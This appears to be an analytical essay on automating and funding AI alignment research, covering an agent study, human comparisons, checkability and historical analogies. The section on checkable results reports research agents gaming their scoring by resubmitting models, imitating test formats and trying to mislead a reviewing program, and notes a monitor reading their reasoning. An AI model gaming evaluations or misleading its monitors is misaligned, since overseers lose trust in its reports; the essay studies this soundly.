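*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this kind of work. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small AI models, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

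For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could also read each other's results.

A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve results on every test. A method that closes 81 per cent of the gap on one test and 1 per cent on another scores 9 per cent (√(0.81 × 0.01) = 0.09), whereas the ordinary average is 41 per cent.

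The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic reported that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never been told about. The gains mostly held up in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

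For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with an average of 20 per cent for the human ideas. The best human idea came much closer, and Anthropic puts the agents' lead over it at only 20 per cent.

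Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the checks on general ability, though a second attempt might have fixed some of those ideas.

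Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. This result bears more directly on the shortage of senior scientists, because it suggests that agents may not need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start on problems this well defined.

AI agents also cost less than human researchers, about $4 an hour compared with $150, not counting the chips that trained the models. At those rates, $100 million buys 25 million hours of agents' time or about 670,000 hours of researchers' time.

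But adding more agents may bring quickly diminishing returns (a low λ), because most of the existing ones pursued one idea, like the contractors in the cancer virus programme. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, and on power seeking 95 per cent did.

The study also included an early test of whether a weaker model can make a stronger one safer. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the score of an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on a set of simulated conversations to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet had been improving its method on those same conversations, so the score may overstate the improvement. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains from any of their methods last through extensive further training for other tasks.

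### Why the results have to be checkable

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Others imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Another copy of Opus 4.8 looked for cheating, partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this may not work on future models. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap on another alignment task but also found ways to game the scoring, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026).

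Checking also limits how much time automation saves. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten weeks, including two spent checking the results. If agents do everything else, the researcher can oversee five projects in the same time. If checking takes five weeks, the researcher can oversee only two, however many agents the funder pays for. Senior researchers are best able to check difficult work, and they are already scarce.

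*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research is very hard to check. A computer can test whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much larger one, and they may all make the same mistake. Even AI agents that are not trying to deceive anyone could therefore produce a convincing but false case that a model is safe. Because training rewards work that looks right, the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.

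Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 per cent chance of failing to detect that a model is dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them fail, the chance rises to just over 10 per cent.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in AI safety the error may come to light only after a company has released a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, or break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Researchers have not yet shown that either works well enough.

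The Human Genome Project is the best precedent for automating research. Its laboratories could rely on machines because they had an agreed limit on errors and could measure whether they met it. Anthropic's study had a fairly similar standard for its ten faults, but nobody has one for the overall safety of a very capable model.

### Objections to the Manhattan Project analogy

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a model's public release. The head of a company decides when to release a model, and the harm may come later from what users do with it. Safeguards therefore have to keep working after millions of people start using the model, which weakens the case for secure government laboratories as a complete solution but not the case for funding more research.

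The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), adds that the Manhattan Project was a government programme, whereas business leaders with large conflicts of interest run AI development. Hammond's plan partly addresses this objection by forcing companies to take part. Hammond concedes that the analogy is imperfect and uses it mainly to argue for mastering the technology instead of pausing it.

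Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object to secrecy and central control. They were writing about a national project to build AI that is useful across many fields, but Hammond's plan shares some of its features. They recommend Apollo's public, civilian approach because they expect a secret, military-style programme to make the public distrust AI. They think nuclear power lost public trust through its association with weapons, but this example is weak evidence because high construction costs also held nuclear power back.

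Celera is a better example of the harm of restricting knowledge, since its control of gene data reduced later research on those genes. However, publishing everything about a dangerous model could help people misuse it. Hammond would keep only the riskiest work secret and give outside scientists access to other large models.

Crash programmes have also started from mistaken beliefs about a rival. The Manhattan Project's scientists feared a bomb that Germany never seriously tried to build. In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 it estimated that the Soviets had four, about a tenth of the American total.

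These cases are a strong warning against racing to build powerful AI out of fear that a rival might build it first. They are a weaker argument against safety research, because a model can harm its maker's own country even without a rival. But the safety proposals depend on beliefs about timing. The proposal for $100 million grants assumes that very powerful AI will arrive soon. If it arrives later, funders will have spent too fast, but they will still have whatever the research found.

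### Capabilities and easy measures

Spillovers were a benefit in most of the surges in this history, but in AI safety they can be harmful, because a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful and speed up the development of stronger ones. Training on human judgements had this effect. Agents that search for better safety training could also search for ways to improve coding ability if someone gave them different tests. Some companies openly pursue both safety and more capable AI. Safe Superintelligence, which has reportedly raised $8 billion, plans to advance AI's abilities while keeping safety ahead, according to Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*.

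The proposal for $100 million grants accepts that automating theoretical research could also advance AI capabilities. It argues that AI companies plan to automate alignment research anyway, and that some of the gains would be specific to safety. Under the proposal, recipients would publish cautiously and stop if they were helping capabilities more than alignment. The second safeguard depends on recipients voluntarily giving up a large grant. The risk is smaller for work such as testing and monitoring, which finds faults without making a model more capable.

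Without a good measure of success, a surge of funding may also go to whatever work produces papers or test scores fastest. The post acknowledges that researchers might learn to raise the chosen measure without improving safety, and proposes ending a programme when that happens. But funders would first have to notice, and the staff and contractors who depend on a large programme will want it to continue. Anthropic's study suggests that using several tests is a partial safeguard. Methods that agents developed on several tests improved results elsewhere, while methods developed on only one did not.

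### More money or more time

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that competition was making safety harder to prioritise and calling for more coordination between companies and governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable AI, with outside monitors and eventually an international agreement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea, and President Trump rejected it. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile account, argues that the resulting rules would protect the largest companies from smaller rivals.

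The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage their employees from discussing these dangers, which would be odd if the warnings were marketing. He also reports a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. But voters in another poll ranked AI only 22nd out of 39 issues, so politicians may not feel much pressure to act.

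Suppose today's researchers would need ten years to make very capable AI safe. The table gives rough estimates, based on the research production function, of how many times more researchers the field would need to finish sooner.

| Years available | Researchers needed if λ = 0.5 | Researchers needed if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 times as many | 8.5 times |
| 4 | 6.3 times | 3.4 times |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
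| 8 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Having six years instead of four reduces the workforce needed by more than half if λ is 0.5. Time matters even more if some of the work has to wait for a discovery that money cannot speed up. A delay would also let today's researchers train more supervisors.

Delay also has drawbacks. People would wait longer for AI's benefits, and companies or countries that refused to slow down could overtake those that did. Researchers would spend the extra time on existing models, but the next generation might behave differently, which is why Hammond wanted to build stronger models early.

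COVID-19 vaccines are the best historical case for spending faster. The harm from each month of delay far exceeded the extra spending, and researchers could tell within months whether a vaccine worked. This strongly supports funding work on AI faults that researchers can already measure, but gives little reason for or against funding work on the open theoretical questions.

For those questions, the War on Cancer supports gaining time, because extra money in 1971 could not supply the missing biology. The support is only moderate because nobody could postpone cancer while biologists caught up, so the case cannot show whether governments can hold back a technology. Apollo included a pause that worked, when NASA stopped crewed flights after the 1967 fire and still met its deadline. But NASA controlled every American launch, whereas no single company or government controls AI development.

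In 2020 governments funded COVID-19 vaccines and also restricted daily life, which slowed the spread of the virus while companies tested the vaccines. The restrictions came at great economic cost, but most governments could impose them without waiting for other countries to agree. A slowdown in AI would need the cooperation of rival companies and, before long, of both the United States and China.
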